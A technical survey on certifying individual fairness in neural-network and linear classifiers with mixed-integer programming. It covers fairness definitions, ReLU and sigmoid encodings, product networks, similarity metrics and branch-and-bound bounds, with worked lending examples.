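# Mixed-integer programming for certified individual fairness in classifiers, and how it scales against gradient-based training

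## What individual fairness requires and what a mixed-integer program does

Individual fairness requires a model to give similar outputs to similar people. Suppose a man and a woman with the same income, debts, savings and repayment history apply to a bank for the same loan. A classifier, a program that sorts applicants into "approve" and "refuse", scores the man at 0.71 and the woman at 0.46, and the bank lends to anyone above 0.5. The two differ only in sex, which does not bear on repayment, so the classifier is individually unfair. Apple faced an accusation of this kind over its credit card in 2019, after a couple who shared all their bank accounts and assets received different credit limits. Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi (2022), in *FETA*, used that case as their model for outside audits of a lender's classifier.

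One pair of similar people treated differently is enough to show that a classifier is unfair. Showing that it is fair is harder, because the claim covers every pair of similar people who might apply, including people who appear in no dataset. Mixed-integer programming, a family of methods for optimisation problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, can in principle either find an unfairly treated pair or prove that none exists. The computing time it needs can grow very quickly with the size of the classifier. Engineers train most classifiers by gradient descent, which is far faster but does not prove that the classifier is fair.

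### Three definitions

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the principle the mathematical form on which later work builds. They assume a similarity metric d, a function that says how alike two people are for the task at hand. Two people with matching credit histories may be close for the purposes of a loan and far apart for a nursing post. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the metric, want it open to public dispute, and count justifying its availability among the most challenging parts of their framework. Their classifier M assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes, and it is fair if

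D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y,

where D is a distance between distributions. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For a yes/no decision D can be the difference between two chances of approval, so applicants at distance 0.1 may have chances that differ by at most ten percentage points. The randomness matters here. Under a deterministic rule, any two people with different answers are a full 1 apart in outcome, and the condition would allow that only for people whom the metric places at opposite extremes.

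A version with two fixed thresholds suits verification better. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, call a model f fair if

d(x′, x″) ≤ ε implies |f(x′) − f(x″)| ≤ δ, for all valid inputs x′ and x″.

ε-δ individual fairness requires that any two individuals within distance ε of each other receive outputs that differ by at most δ. It places no constraint on pairs further apart than ε. A pair that violates the condition is a counterexample. John and colleagues build their distance metric from a separate threshold for each set of features. A bank could, for example, treat two applicants as similar when their ages differ by at most two years and their incomes by at most $1,000.

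Attribute-flip fairness sets those thresholds to infinity for sensitive attributes, which are features such as sex or race that should not affect the decision, and to zero for all other features. Two people who differ only in sensitive attributes must then get the same decision. Formally, the classifier g must satisfy g(n, s) = g(n, s′) for every n, where n is a person's other features and s and s′ are any two settings of the sensitive ones. This notion goes back to *Fairness Testing* (2017), which introduced a causality-based measure of discrimination and Themis, a tool that generates test cases to measure it.

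Group fairness compares averages across groups, such as the rates at which women and men receive loans, and a lender can satisfy it while deliberately approving the wrong women. Individual fairness depends on the worst-treated pair of people, so a single counterexample violates it even if the averages are good.

### Certificates and test scores

A certificate is a proof that a fairness condition holds for every input in a stated set. A local certificate covers the people similar to one given person, while a global certificate covers all similar pairs in the input space. A model with global individual fairness also has local individual fairness at every input, as Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *Correct-By-Construction*, but the reverse need not hold. Global fairness is harder to certify because both people in the pair are unknowns. The same gap exists for robustness, which requires that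 small changes to an input leave the prediction unchanged. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, explain that local robustness concerns one run of the network at a time, while global robustness relates two runs.

A good score on test data is neither kind of certificate, because it covers only finitely many points and violations may lie between them. For example, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, train a classifier with a single feature on the points 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and it labels all five correctly. Its prediction switches from 0 to 1 at about 0.6946. An auditor who examines only the training points finds that the prediction stays constant around each one for every ε below about 0.0054, the gap between 0.6946 and 0.7. At 0.6946 itself, the prediction changes for every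 positive ε. More data would narrow the gaps between points without closing them, and *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) states more generally that guaranteeing fairness under a metric from samples alone is information-theoretically impossible. Themis and later testing tools can still show that a classifier discriminates by finding real cases, but finding none does not show that it is fair.

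### Why the tolerance δ matters

For classifiers, John and colleagues suggest δ = 0 on the class label, so similar people must get the same class. With continuous features, only a useless classifier can meet this requirement.

Suppose each feature varies continuously over an interval and every combination of values is a possible person, so the possible people fill a box. The straight line between any two people a and b stays inside the box. If we divide that line into steps shorter than ε, the two ends of each step are similar people, so they share a class. The class therefore stays the same from a to b. Since this holds for any a and b, the classifier gives everyone in the box the same answer. Izza and Marques-Silva prove this for every ε > 0 and extend it to categorical features. If distance counts the features that differ and ε allows one to change, then changing one feature at a time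 links any two people, so the classifier must again be constant.

A tolerance δ on the score avoids the collapse, because small differences may now add up along the chain. The chain also limits how small δ can be. If n steps of length at most ε join two people, their scores can differ by at most nδ. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1 and distance is the largest difference in any single feature. With ε = 0.2, five steps join any two people, so a model whose scores run from near 0 to near 1 cannot have a δ much below 0.2. A far smaller certified δ would mean that the scores barely respond to the continuous features. Yes/no features can be exempt from this limit, since a person cannot move from "no" to "yes" in small steps.

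Other authors keep the class label and exempt people near the boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra class for "cannot certify" and forbids only giving two nearby points different ordinary classes. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) compares a pair only if the network classifies at least one of the two with high confidence, because a sound network should have low confidence near a decision boundary. Both approaches leave some borderline applicants unprotected, and unequal treatment is easiest to imagine for them. Attribute-flip fairness needs no such exemption because it counts people as similar only if all their non-sensitive features match exactly. No chain of similar people therefore connects a poor applicant to a rich one, and the classifier can treat the two differently without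 breaking the rule.

### Blind models

The simplest way to obtain attribute-flip fairness is to withhold the sensitive attributes, an approach also called fairness through unawareness. A blind model, trained without these attributes, has no input through which sex or race could act directly, so two applicants who differ only in sex get the same score. The certificate is immediate and holds for every input, and it needs no solver.

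Other features can still stand in for the missing one. Dwork and colleagues call these redundant encodings. They cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the preferences his male friends stated on Facebook, without needing his own profile entry. Redlining, the refusal of loans to certain neighbourhoods, uses the address in the same way. Leaving the feature out can even cause errors. In one of their examples, the most talented members of a minority go into engineering, while the most talented members of the majority go into finance. An employer who ignores group membership and hires from finance picks the wrong members of the minority.

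Unlike the attribute-flip condition, a similarity metric can account for features that stand in for the sensitive attribute. In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) fit a model that predicts the sensitive attribute from the remaining features, then define a distance that ignores differences along the directions that model uses. Two people who differ only along those directions count as similar, so a blind model, which is not given the sensitive attribute, can still fail if it relies on them. For the blind networks they examined, the certified bound on the score gap between similar people exceeded 0.5 once ε reached 0.25, so the certificate could no longer rule out opposite decisions at a cut-off of 0.5.

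### Linear programs, whole numbers and branch and bound

A linear program is an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Dwork and colleagues propose one in which the unknowns are the probabilities of each outcome for each person on a list, the objective is the lender's expected loss, and the Lipschitz condition supplies constraints for every pair of people. Solvers handle linear programs efficiently enough to manage the 499,500 pairs that a thousand applicants make. The solution covers only the people on the list, and Dwork and colleagues leave extending it to everyone else as a further challenge.

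A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be integers. The most useful of these are binary variables, which must be 0 or 1 and can represent a yes/no fact or an on/off switch. They generally make the problem much harder because a hundred of them allow about 10³⁰ combinations. Solvers avoid trying them all by using relaxations, which are easier versions of a problem made by dropping or loosening constraints. A relaxation's optimum bounds the original problem's optimum.

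A small invented case shows how this works. A scoring rule adds 0.12 if an applicant owns a home, 0.09 if she has a guarantor and 0.06 if she has a savings account. A difference in these three facts adds 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 respectively to the distance between two applicants, and applicants within ε = 0.8 count as similar. To find the largest score gap between similar applicants, let a, b and c equal 1 where the first applicant has the asset and the second lacks it, and

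maximise 0.12a + 0.09b + 0.06c subject to 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.3c ≤ 0.8, with a, b, c ∈ {0, 1}.

The solver first lets the variables take any value between 0 and 1. The largest gap is then 0.1875, at a = 1, b = 0.75, c = 0. This solution is not a real pair, because an applicant either has a guarantor or does not. But the relaxed problem includes every real pair, so 0.1875 is an upper bound on the largest gap for any real pair. Rounding b down to 0 gives a real pair with a gap of 0.12, which is a lower bound on that same gap.

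The solver now splits the problem on b:

- With b = 0, the relaxation gives a = c = 1 and a gap of 0.18. These are whole numbers, so the pair is real and the lower bound rises to 0.18.
- With b = 1, the relaxation gives a = 0.8 and a gap of 0.186, so the overall upper bound falls to 0.186. This half needs another split. Setting a = 1 breaks the distance limit, and a = 0 gives at most 0.15, less than the pair already in hand.

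Nothing remains to search, and the two bounds are both 0.18. This procedure, called branch and bound, splits the problem by fixing integer variables and discards the parts that their bounds rule out.

The bank may not need the exact answer. If its tolerance δ is 0.19, the first relaxation proves the rule fair without any splitting. If δ is 0.15, the pair with a gap of 0.18 is a counterexample, and the search can end there. Only a tolerance from 0.18 to just below 0.186 requires the whole search. The upper bound is valid throughout the search because it covers every part of the problem the solver has not discarded, and more time can only tighten it. Benussi and colleagues therefore call their method "anytime". They stop the solver after 180 seconds and report the certified upper bound, δ\*, on how far the outputs for two similar people can differ.

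Early stopping loosens a certificate but keeps it valid. Approximations in the program have a similar effect, provided they only enlarge the set of pairs considered. A verifier that uses them is sound, meaning every "fair" verdict is correct, but incomplete, meaning it may fail to certify a fair model. It may also find spurious counterexamples, which are pairs that the real model treats alike. John and colleagues discard these and continue searching.

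Worst-case solving time is still exponential, but solvers have become much faster in practice. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) report speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude since the early 2000s from better algorithms and faster hardware combined.

### Networks, gradient descent and the usual datasets

Most of the classifiers in this literature are small neural networks. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result t through an activation function. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, t), which is t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. A worked example in Athavale and colleagues' 2026 paper uses a network that adds the outputs of two ReLU units, max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). For inputs between 0 and 1, the sum is 2x₁ when x₁ exceeds x₂, and x₁ + x₂ otherwise. Both pieces are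 linear, and a binary variable can represent which one applies. A sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), a smooth S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and is commonly used to turn the final sum into a probability. The curve has no linear pieces, so a linear program can only enclose it between straight segments.

Gradient descent sets the weights by computing how the average error on a batch of examples would change with each weight, moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeating. Vidal and Ferry class it as a heuristic because it doesn't guarantee the best weights. The same technique can search for an unfairly treated pair by following the gradient of the score gap. Any gap it finds is a lower bound on the worst gap, and if it finds no unfair pair, one may still exist. John and colleagues therefore rule out ordinary gradient methods for certification, which needs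 an upper bound.

Six tabular datasets recur in the experiments. The record counts for the first four are those of Benussi and colleagues after cleaning.

- Adult: predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, from 45,222 records, with sex and race as sensitive attributes.
- German: classify 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks, with a combined field for sex and marital status as the sensitive attribute.
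- Credit: predict which of 30,000 people will default on their payments, with sex as the sensitive attribute.
- Crime: predict the rate of violent crime in 1,993 communities, with the racial make-up of the population as the sensitive attribute; the output is a number, not a class.
- Compas: predict whether a criminal defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend within two years.
- Law School: predict whether an American law student will pass the bar exam.

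## Encoding a network, two people and their similarity as one program

Certifying that a network f is ε-δ individually fair means solving one optimisation problem:

maximise |f(x′) − f(x″)| over all pairs of people x′ and x″ with d(x′, x″) ≤ ε.

The network is fair exactly when this maximum, δₘₐₓ, is at most δ. ReLUs, sigmoids and the squares in many similarity metrics are nonlinear, so a MILP needs a linear version of each. Some of these versions are exact. The others only allow extra pairs or outputs, so the certificate remains sound.

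A model small enough to solve by hand will serve as an example. It gives an applicant the score

f(r, s) = max(0, r + 0.4s − 0.6),

where r is a repayment record between 0 and 1 and s is a sensitive attribute that equals 0 or 1. Two applicants are similar if their records differ by at most 0.1, whatever their values of s. The model is a single ReLU unit that adds 0.4 for membership of one group, so it is clearly unfair. What remains to find is the largest score gap between two similar applicants.

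### One neuron

Let t be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU neuron and y = max(0, t) its output. Suppose t always lies between two known constants, l below zero and u above it. The big-M encoding describes the neuron with a binary variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ t,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ t − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ t. Combined with y ≥ t, this forces y = t, and y ≥ 0 then requires t ≥ 0. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0. Combined with y ≥ 0, this forces y = 0, and y ≥ t then requires t ≤ 0. Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that the constraints admit exactly the pairs (t, y) that a ReLU neuron can produce. Repeating the constraints for every neuron and adding the equations that link consecutive layers describes the whole network exactly.

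In the example, t = r + 0.4s − 0.6 ranges from −0.6, when r and s are both 0, to 0.8, when both are 1, so the third and fourth inequalities are y ≤ 0.8a and y ≤ t + 0.6(1 − a).

A neuron needs no binary variable if l ≥ 0, because it always passes t on unchanged, or if u ≤ 0, because it always outputs 0. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call such neurons stable and use binary variables only for the unstable ones. They also keep l and u separate, which describes the neuron more tightly than the single large constant M that several earlier verifiers had used for both bounds, −M below and M above.

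Branch and bound begins with a relaxation in which a may take any value from 0 to 1. The inequality y ≤ u·a then gives a ≥ y/u. Putting this into the fourth inequality, where a has the negative coefficient l, gives y ≤ t − l + l·y/u, which rearranges to

y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

Along with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ t, this confines the point (t, y) to a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). For the real neuron, the point lies on the two lower edges. For the relaxed neuron, it can lie anywhere in the triangle. In the example, the upper edge is y ≤ (0.8/1.4)(t + 0.6), so the relaxed output can reach 0.343 instead of 0 at t = 0, and 0.629 instead of 0.5 at t = 0.5. Gokavarapu shows that no smaller convex region contains the graph of a single neuron with these bounds. Reducing the error therefore requires narrower bounds or branching on a.

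### Where the bounds come from

The encoding is exact only if l and u are valid. If u were set to 0.4 instead of 0.8 for the example neuron, the constraints y ≥ t and y ≤ 0.4a would rule out every applicant with t above 0.4, and the solver would report a largest gap of 0.4. Some of the excluded applicants belong to pairs with a gap of 0.5, so a certificate for δ = 0.45 would be false. Bounds that are too wide keep the encoding exact, but they enlarge the triangle and usually lengthen the search.

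Interval arithmetic is the fastest way to get valid bounds. A neuron's weighted sum, including the constant, reaches its upper bound when every input with a positive weight is at its highest value and every input with a negative weight is at its lowest. The reverse gives the lower bound. Applying the ReLU to both bounds gives the range of the neuron's output, which is an input range for the same calculation in the next layer.

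Interval arithmetic can give bounds that are far too wide. Suppose one neuron outputs max(0, x) and another outputs max(0, 1 − x), with x between 0 and 1. Their sum is always 1, but interval arithmetic gives it the range 0 to 2 because each output can separately reach 0 or 1. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) explains that the bounds are loose because each neuron's bound is computed independently from the worst case of the previous layer, and these worst cases may conflict.

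Linear programs give narrower bounds. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) describes how a solver can maximise and then minimise each neuron's value over the relaxed constraints of the neurons that feed it. In the case above, this gives exactly 1. The method requires solving two linear programs per neuron, so Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic. They use linear programming only for neurons that interval arithmetic has not shown to be stable, since narrower bounds on a stable neuron would not improve the program.

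Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, write the neuron without l and u. They split t into positive and negative parts and use a binary variable to force one of them to be zero. This is also exact, but it still needs bounds, because once the solver relaxes the binary variable, any y above max(0, t) satisfies these constraints.

### Two people, two copies of the network

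Computer scientists call a condition on pairs, such as individual fairness, a hyperproperty, and they have a standard way to check one: run two copies of a program side by side and treat them as one larger program. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, apply the idea to neural networks. Their product network takes both people's features as one long input. Where a layer of the original network has weight matrix W and constants b, the product network has

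W 0
0 W

and b written out twice. The zero blocks keep either copy from affecting the other. Only the similarity constraints and the final comparison of outputs connect the two people, and any verifier that handles ordinary networks can handle the result.

Each person's features are variables of the program. A continuous feature such as income becomes a real variable between two limits. A categorical feature such as marital status becomes a set of binary variables, one per category, with a constraint that exactly one equals 1. Without that constraint, the solver could return a person who is both married and single. For attribute-flip fairness, Akash and colleagues set all the non-protected features of the two people equal and let only the protected ones differ.

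Duplicating the network makes the program harder to solve because it squares the maximum number of on/off patterns, from 2ᴺ for a network with N unstable neurons to 2²ᴺ for its product network. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) finds that solvers generally return inaccurate bounds once a single network has hundreds of unstable neurons.

Robustness checks need variables for only one copy of the network, because one input is fixed and its output is a known number. Tjeng and colleagues fix one image of a handwritten digit, let a second image vary within a small distance ε of it, and check whether the network's answer can change. Mohammadi and colleagues use the same arrangement for attribute-flip fairness. They fix an applicant, let only the sensitive features vary, and require the opposite decision. Both checks give local certificates. A very large ε would in principle extend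 a robustness check to the whole input space, but Zhang and Sun note that this rarely works in practice.

Fixing one person also narrows the range of values each neuron can take, because the other person must be nearby. When Tjeng and colleagues computed bounds as if the second image could be any image, the average check took 58 seconds instead of 3.5. Benussi and colleagues have to use the wider ranges in their global program because their bounds must hold for all possible people at once.

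### Solving the example

The example now has a complete program. With one and two strokes marking the two applicants, it is

maximise y′ − y″ subject to −0.1 ≤ r′ − r″ ≤ 0.1 and the neuron constraints for each copy.

The objective needs no absolute value, because swapping the two applicants reverses the sign of the gap.

The solver first relaxes a′, a″, s′ and s″ to lie between 0 and 1. The relaxed maximum is 0.629, at r′ = 0.7, s′ = 1 and r″ = 0.6, s″ = 0. Both applicants are possible, but the relaxed output for the first is too high because, at her neuron's input of t′ = 0.5, the relaxation puts y′ on the upper edge of the triangle, with a′ = 0.786. The real model scores her at 0.5 and the other applicant at 0. The solver has therefore found a real pair with a gap of 0.5 and proved that no pair has a gap above 0.629.

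Next it branches on a′, the first copy's neuron:

- With a′ = 0, the first applicant scores 0, so the gap cannot be positive.
- With a′ = 1, y′ equals t′. Since y″ is at least t″, the gap is at most t′ − t″ = (r′ − r″) + 0.4(s′ − s″), and this is at most 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

The upper bound drops to 0.5, which equals the real pair's gap, so the search ends. The second copy's neuron needs no branching because maximising the gap pushes y″ down onto the lower edges of its triangle, where the relaxed neuron's output equals the real one's.

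A local check can give a much more favourable result. An applicant with r = 0.2 and s = 0 scores 0. People similar to her have records between 0.1 and 0.3, so the largest t among them is 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the largest gap is also 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.2, the model can be certified as locally fair at this applicant even though it fails the global test by a wide margin. The unfairness is worst among applicants with records of 0.6 or more, so an auditor who sampled only weak records would underestimate it.

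In the same example, the relaxation loses the link between the two copies because it treats them separately. If both copies have the same inputs, r = 0.6 and s = 0, then both neurons receive t = 0 and the real gap is zero. But the relaxation can set one output to 0.343 and the other to 0, because it has no constraint requiring identical people to receive identical scores. Only branching or narrower bounds can restore the link.

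### The sigmoid at the end

Most classifiers turn their final sum t into a probability σ(t), where σ is the sigmoid. If only the class matters, the program can leave the sigmoid out. Because σ is increasing and σ(0) = 0.5, σ(t) ≥ 0.5 exactly when t ≥ 0, so a counterexample is a similar pair with t′ ≥ 0 and t″ < 0. Khedr and Shoukry compare only classes, with the threshold at 0.5, so they need only ReLU constraints.

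A check around one fixed person can omit the sigmoid even when it compares scores. The fixed person's score is known, so the largest gap occurs where the other person's t is highest or lowest. The solver finds those two values, and the sigmoid can be applied to them afterwards.

This shortcut fails with two unknown people, because the pair with the largest gap before the sigmoid may not have the largest gap after it. Final sums of 0.5 and −0.5 give scores of 0.622 and 0.378, a gap of 0.245. Sums of 4.5 and 3.5 are also 1 apart, but they give scores of 0.989 and 0.971, a gap of 0.018. The slope of the sigmoid never exceeds ¼, so a quarter of the largest gap between sums is a valid but crude bound on the score gap. It can greatly overstate the unfairness of a model whose similar pairs have sums further from zero, because it treats every pair as if it were where the sigmoid is steepest.

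The program that Akash and colleagues print omits the softmax, the counterpart of the sigmoid for several classes, and compares the largest output of one copy of the network with the largest output of the other. This matters because their tolerance of 0.05 refers to predicted scores, and a difference of 0.05 in the raw outputs is not a difference of five percentage points. With two output neurons, the printed objective could even miss a reversed decision, since outputs of (3, 1) and (1, 3) select opposite classes but have the same maximum.

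Benussi and colleagues keep the sigmoid and enclose it between two chains of straight segments. They divide the range of t at M grid points, including zero, where the curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards. To the right of zero, the line joining neighbouring points on the curve gives a lower bound, and the tangent at the midpoint gives an upper bound. To the left, these roles are reversed. Adjacent segments might not meet, so at each grid point they take the smaller lower-bound value and the larger upper-bound value, then connect the values in each chain with straight lines.

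Suppose the grid points are −2, 0 and 2. The true score at t = 0 is 0.5. At that point, the tangent taken at t = 1 is 0.534 and the tangent taken at t = −1 is 0.466, and the program allows any score between these values. It could therefore give two identical people with t = 0 scores that differ by 0.069. If t = 0 is reachable, more solving time would not bring the certified bound below 0.069, and lowering it further would require a finer grid.

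The encoding gives every grid point a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must sum to 1, and the weighted average of the grid points must equal t. Binary variables select one interval and force all the weight onto its two end points. Applying the same weights to the stored lower and upper values gives the range that the score may take. This adds 2M variables per neuron, half of them binary. A ReLU network has one sigmoid in each copy, so with M = 32 the two sigmoids add 64 binary variables. In a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, the ReLU units also need at most 64 across both copies.

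Benussi and colleagues prove that the two chains converge to the curve as M grows, and the method also works for other smooth activation functions. For the sigmoid between −5 and 5, they report a maximum error of about 10⁻⁵ at M = 32, the value used in their experiments. That figure looks too low. A straight line across an interval of width h differs from the curve by up to h²/8 times the curve's curvature. The sigmoid's curvature peaks at about 0.096, so evenly spaced intervals of width 10/32 give an error of about 10⁻³. Their points are closer together where the curve is steep, which leaves wider intervals in the tails. Certificates are valid with either error because the chains enclose the curve at any M, but the error limits how small a δ the method can certify.

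### Writing similarity as linear constraints

Tolerances for separate features are already linear. If similar people may differ by at most εᵢ in feature i, the constraints are

−εᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ − x″ᵢ ≤ εᵢ.

The similarity condition does not constrain sensitive attributes. Khedr and Shoukry can therefore check attribute-flip fairness with the same program by setting the tolerances for the other attributes to zero.

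A weighted norm combines the differences into one distance, (Σ θᵢ|x′ᵢ − x″ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with weight θᵢ = 0 for sensitive attributes. As p grows, the distance approaches the feature-wise case, where only the largest difference matters. For p = 1, it is a weighted sum of absolute differences, which the program can express exactly with one extra variable per feature, constrained to be at least x′ᵢ − x″ᵢ and at least x″ᵢ − x′ᵢ. For p = 2, the squares have no exact linear form, so Benussi and colleagues replace the region of similar pairs with a box that contains it. No term of the sum can exceed εᵖ, so the box limits each difference to ε/θᵢ^(1/p).

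Their main metric, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for relations between features:

d(x′, x″) = √((x′ − x″)ᵀ S (x′ − x″)),

where S is a symmetric matrix that never makes the expression under the root negative. A rotation of the coordinates removes the cross terms. Write S = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 and Λ is a diagonal matrix with a non-negative weight Λᵢᵢ for each direction. Let z = Uᵀx be a person's coordinates along those directions. The condition d ≤ ε then becomes

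Σ Λᵢᵢ(z′ᵢ − z″ᵢ)² ≤ ε².

Since no term is negative, each must be at most ε² by itself. Taking the square root gives

|z′ᵢ − z″ᵢ| ≤ ε/√Λᵢᵢ for every direction with Λᵢᵢ > 0.

Directions with zero weight remain free. Each z is a weighted sum of the original features, so these constraints are linear.

Benussi and colleagues derive the same limits, but the full program in their paper has ε² where it should have ε. At ε = 0.2, the printed version would make every side of the box a fifth of the correct length and leave out pairs of people who are similar under the metric, so its bound would not be a valid fairness certificate.

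The correct box includes every similar pair, but it can also include pairs that are much too far apart. Suppose k directions have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. At a corner of the box, the two people differ by ε in each of the k directions, so their distance is √(k·ε²) = ε√k. With two directions, the box admits pairs up to 1.41ε apart. Adult has 40 features after Benussi and colleagues' preprocessing. If a metric ignored four directions and gave the other 36 weight 1, two people at a corner would be 6ε apart. The limits on the features themselves rule out some of these pairs, since a yes/no feature cannot change by 0.2. Even so, a model can fail its certificate because of two people whose distance is several times the limit for similarity.

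The condition d ≤ ε can be encoded exactly as a convex quadratic constraint, which several commercial solvers accept alongside binary variables. The program is then no longer a MILP, and the solver must solve a harder problem at every step.

A metric may also compare people by the output of another network, called an embedding, instead of by their raw features. The program then also needs two copies of the embedding φ, with big-M or piecewise-linear constraints for its neurons, and the box limits the difference between φ(x′) and φ(x″). Benussi and colleagues try this with a one-layer embedding of ten neurons and note that embeddings allow more flexible metrics but are harder to interpret. For example, an applicant can dispute a rule that incomes within $1,000 count as alike much more easily than a coordinate of an embedding.

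### Learning the metric from data

Few tasks come with an agreed metric. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, call this the main barrier to wider use of individual fairness, and they propose to learn the matrix S. Benussi and colleagues do so with a method from Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*. The model that predicts the sensitive attribute from the other features has a vector of weights for each value of the attribute, and these vectors span a sensitive subspace. If P is the matrix that projects any vector onto this subspace, the metric uses

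S = I − P.

Directions inside the subspace get weight 0 and all others get weight 1, which is the case with the factor √k. For a continuous sensitive attribute, such as the racial shares in the Crime data, a linear regression replaces the classifier.

Suppose a model used to build such a metric predicts sex from income and weekly working hours, both scaled from 0 to 1, with weights 3 and 4. The sensitive direction is then (0.6, 0.8), and the distance between two people is |0.8 × (difference in income) − 0.6 × (difference in hours)|. An applicant with income 0.2 and hours 0.1 differs from one with income 0.8 and hours 0.9 by 0.6 in income and 0.8 in hours, so the distance between them is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The metric does not count differences along the sensitive direction, so a certificate with a small δ would require nearly the same credit score for both applicants. A lender could object that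 income matters for repayment whether or not it predicts sex, but the solver cannot resolve that dispute because it takes the metric as given.

The method can also miss proxies, because it finds only directions along which the sensitive attribute varies linearly. If sex were associated with a nonlinear combination of features, such as high income with short hours or low income with long hours, a linear model might assign little weight to either income or hours. The metric would then count the combination as a legitimate difference, and the network could rely on it without violating the fairness condition.

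Mukherjee and colleagues start instead from human judgements about who is comparable. Their FACE method takes groups of examples that deserve the same treatment, such as first names in a language task. Members of a group should differ mainly in sensitive ways, so FACE finds the directions along which they vary most and removes them from the metric. Their EXPLORE method asks people whether two examples are comparable. It assumes that the chance of a "yes" is 2σ(−D), where D is the squared distance, so the chance is 1 at distance zero and falls as the distance grows. It then uses gradient steps to search for the distance matrix that makes the recorded answers most probable. FACE makes fuller use of large groups, but if their members also differ in relevant ways, it can remove those differences from the metric too. EXPLORE copes better with noisy judgements.

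The error of the matrix that FACE learns has a proven bound with two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of examples n grows. The second stays at 1/(ρ − 1) however large n is, where ρ compares the weakest variation along the sensitive directions with the strongest variation from all other causes. If ρ is 5, this second part is 0.25. Two people whose embedded features are 1 apart in ordinary distance could then have a learned distance of 0 and a true distance of up to 0.5, even with unlimited data. An auditor who certified the network at ε = 0.1 under the learned metric would therefore be checking a noticeably different set of pairs from the one intended.

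A fairness certificate is therefore only as good as its metric, because the proof covers only the pairs that are similar under that metric. Mukherjee and colleagues defend learned metrics by arguing that people usually agree more than they disagree about what is fair, so a metric can at least capture the biases they agree on. This is a reasonable argument for using a learned metric, but it does not give that metric the authority of one that a regulator supplies, as Dwork and colleagues envisaged.

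### Why the bound is sound at any time

Any two real people within distance ε, together with the scores that the network gives them, satisfy every constraint of the program, because the ReLU constraints are exact, each sigmoid output lies between its two chains, and the pair lies inside the similarity box. The program's maximum is therefore at least δₘₐₓ. It follows that if the maximum is at most δ, the network is ε-δ individually fair, which is the soundness result of Benussi and colleagues.

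The proof in their appendix has the box condition backwards, with every pair in the box assumed to be within ε. Soundness requires the converse, that every pair within ε is in the box, and the derivation above supplies it. Their theorem also sets δ\* to the real network's gap at the program's optimal pair. This can be too low, because slack in the approximations may lead the solver to a pair whose real gap is not the largest. The safe choice for δ\* is the program's optimal value, or any upper bound on it.

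Branch and bound gives such an upper bound and a lower bound after every step. Benussi and colleagues prove that the gap between the two shrinks to within any chosen precision after finitely many steps, and they set the precision to 10⁻⁵. In the example, a solver that stopped after the first relaxation would certify δ\* = 0.629, and one branching step lowers that value to 0.5.

The lower bound applies only to the program's optimum, which may exceed δₘₐₓ because the program allows the corners of the box and the slack around the sigmoid. The solver's best pair may therefore be a spurious counterexample. To check the pair, an auditor has to compute the actual distance between the two people and run both through the actual network.

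All of this assumes exact arithmetic, while commercial solvers work with rounded numbers. Gokavarapu proposes that verifiers output a proof in exact fractions which a simple program can check without trusting the solver. Such a proof lists multipliers that combine the constraints into the desired bound. For the relaxed example, the upper edge of the first triangle gives y′ ≤ (4/7)(t′ + 3/5). Adding 4/7 of the inequality y″ ≥ t″ to 3/7 of y″ ≥ 0 gives y″ ≥ (4/7)t″. Subtracting this from the first result leaves

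y′ − y″ ≤ (4/7)(t′ − t″ + 3/5) ≤ (4/7)(1/2 + 3/5) = 22/35,

which is the bound of 0.629. After branching, each part of the search needs its own list of multipliers, and the proof is complete once the lists cover every part.

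## Certifying networks that are already trained

The earliest certificates of individual fairness covered models much simpler than a neural network. A linear classifier scores a person with a weighted sum of features plus a constant. The constant cancels when two people are compared, so their score gap is the sum of wᵢ(x′ᵢ − x″ᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight on feature i. If similar people may differ by up to εᵢ in each feature, the gap is at most the sum of |wᵢ|εᵢ. Suppose a loan rule puts weight 2 on income, where similar people differ by at most 0.05, and weight 0.3 on sex, which is coded 0 or 1 and may differ between similar people. The largest gap is then 2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, which can be calculated without a search. Checking whether two similar people can be classified differently is slightly harder, because their scores must also fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

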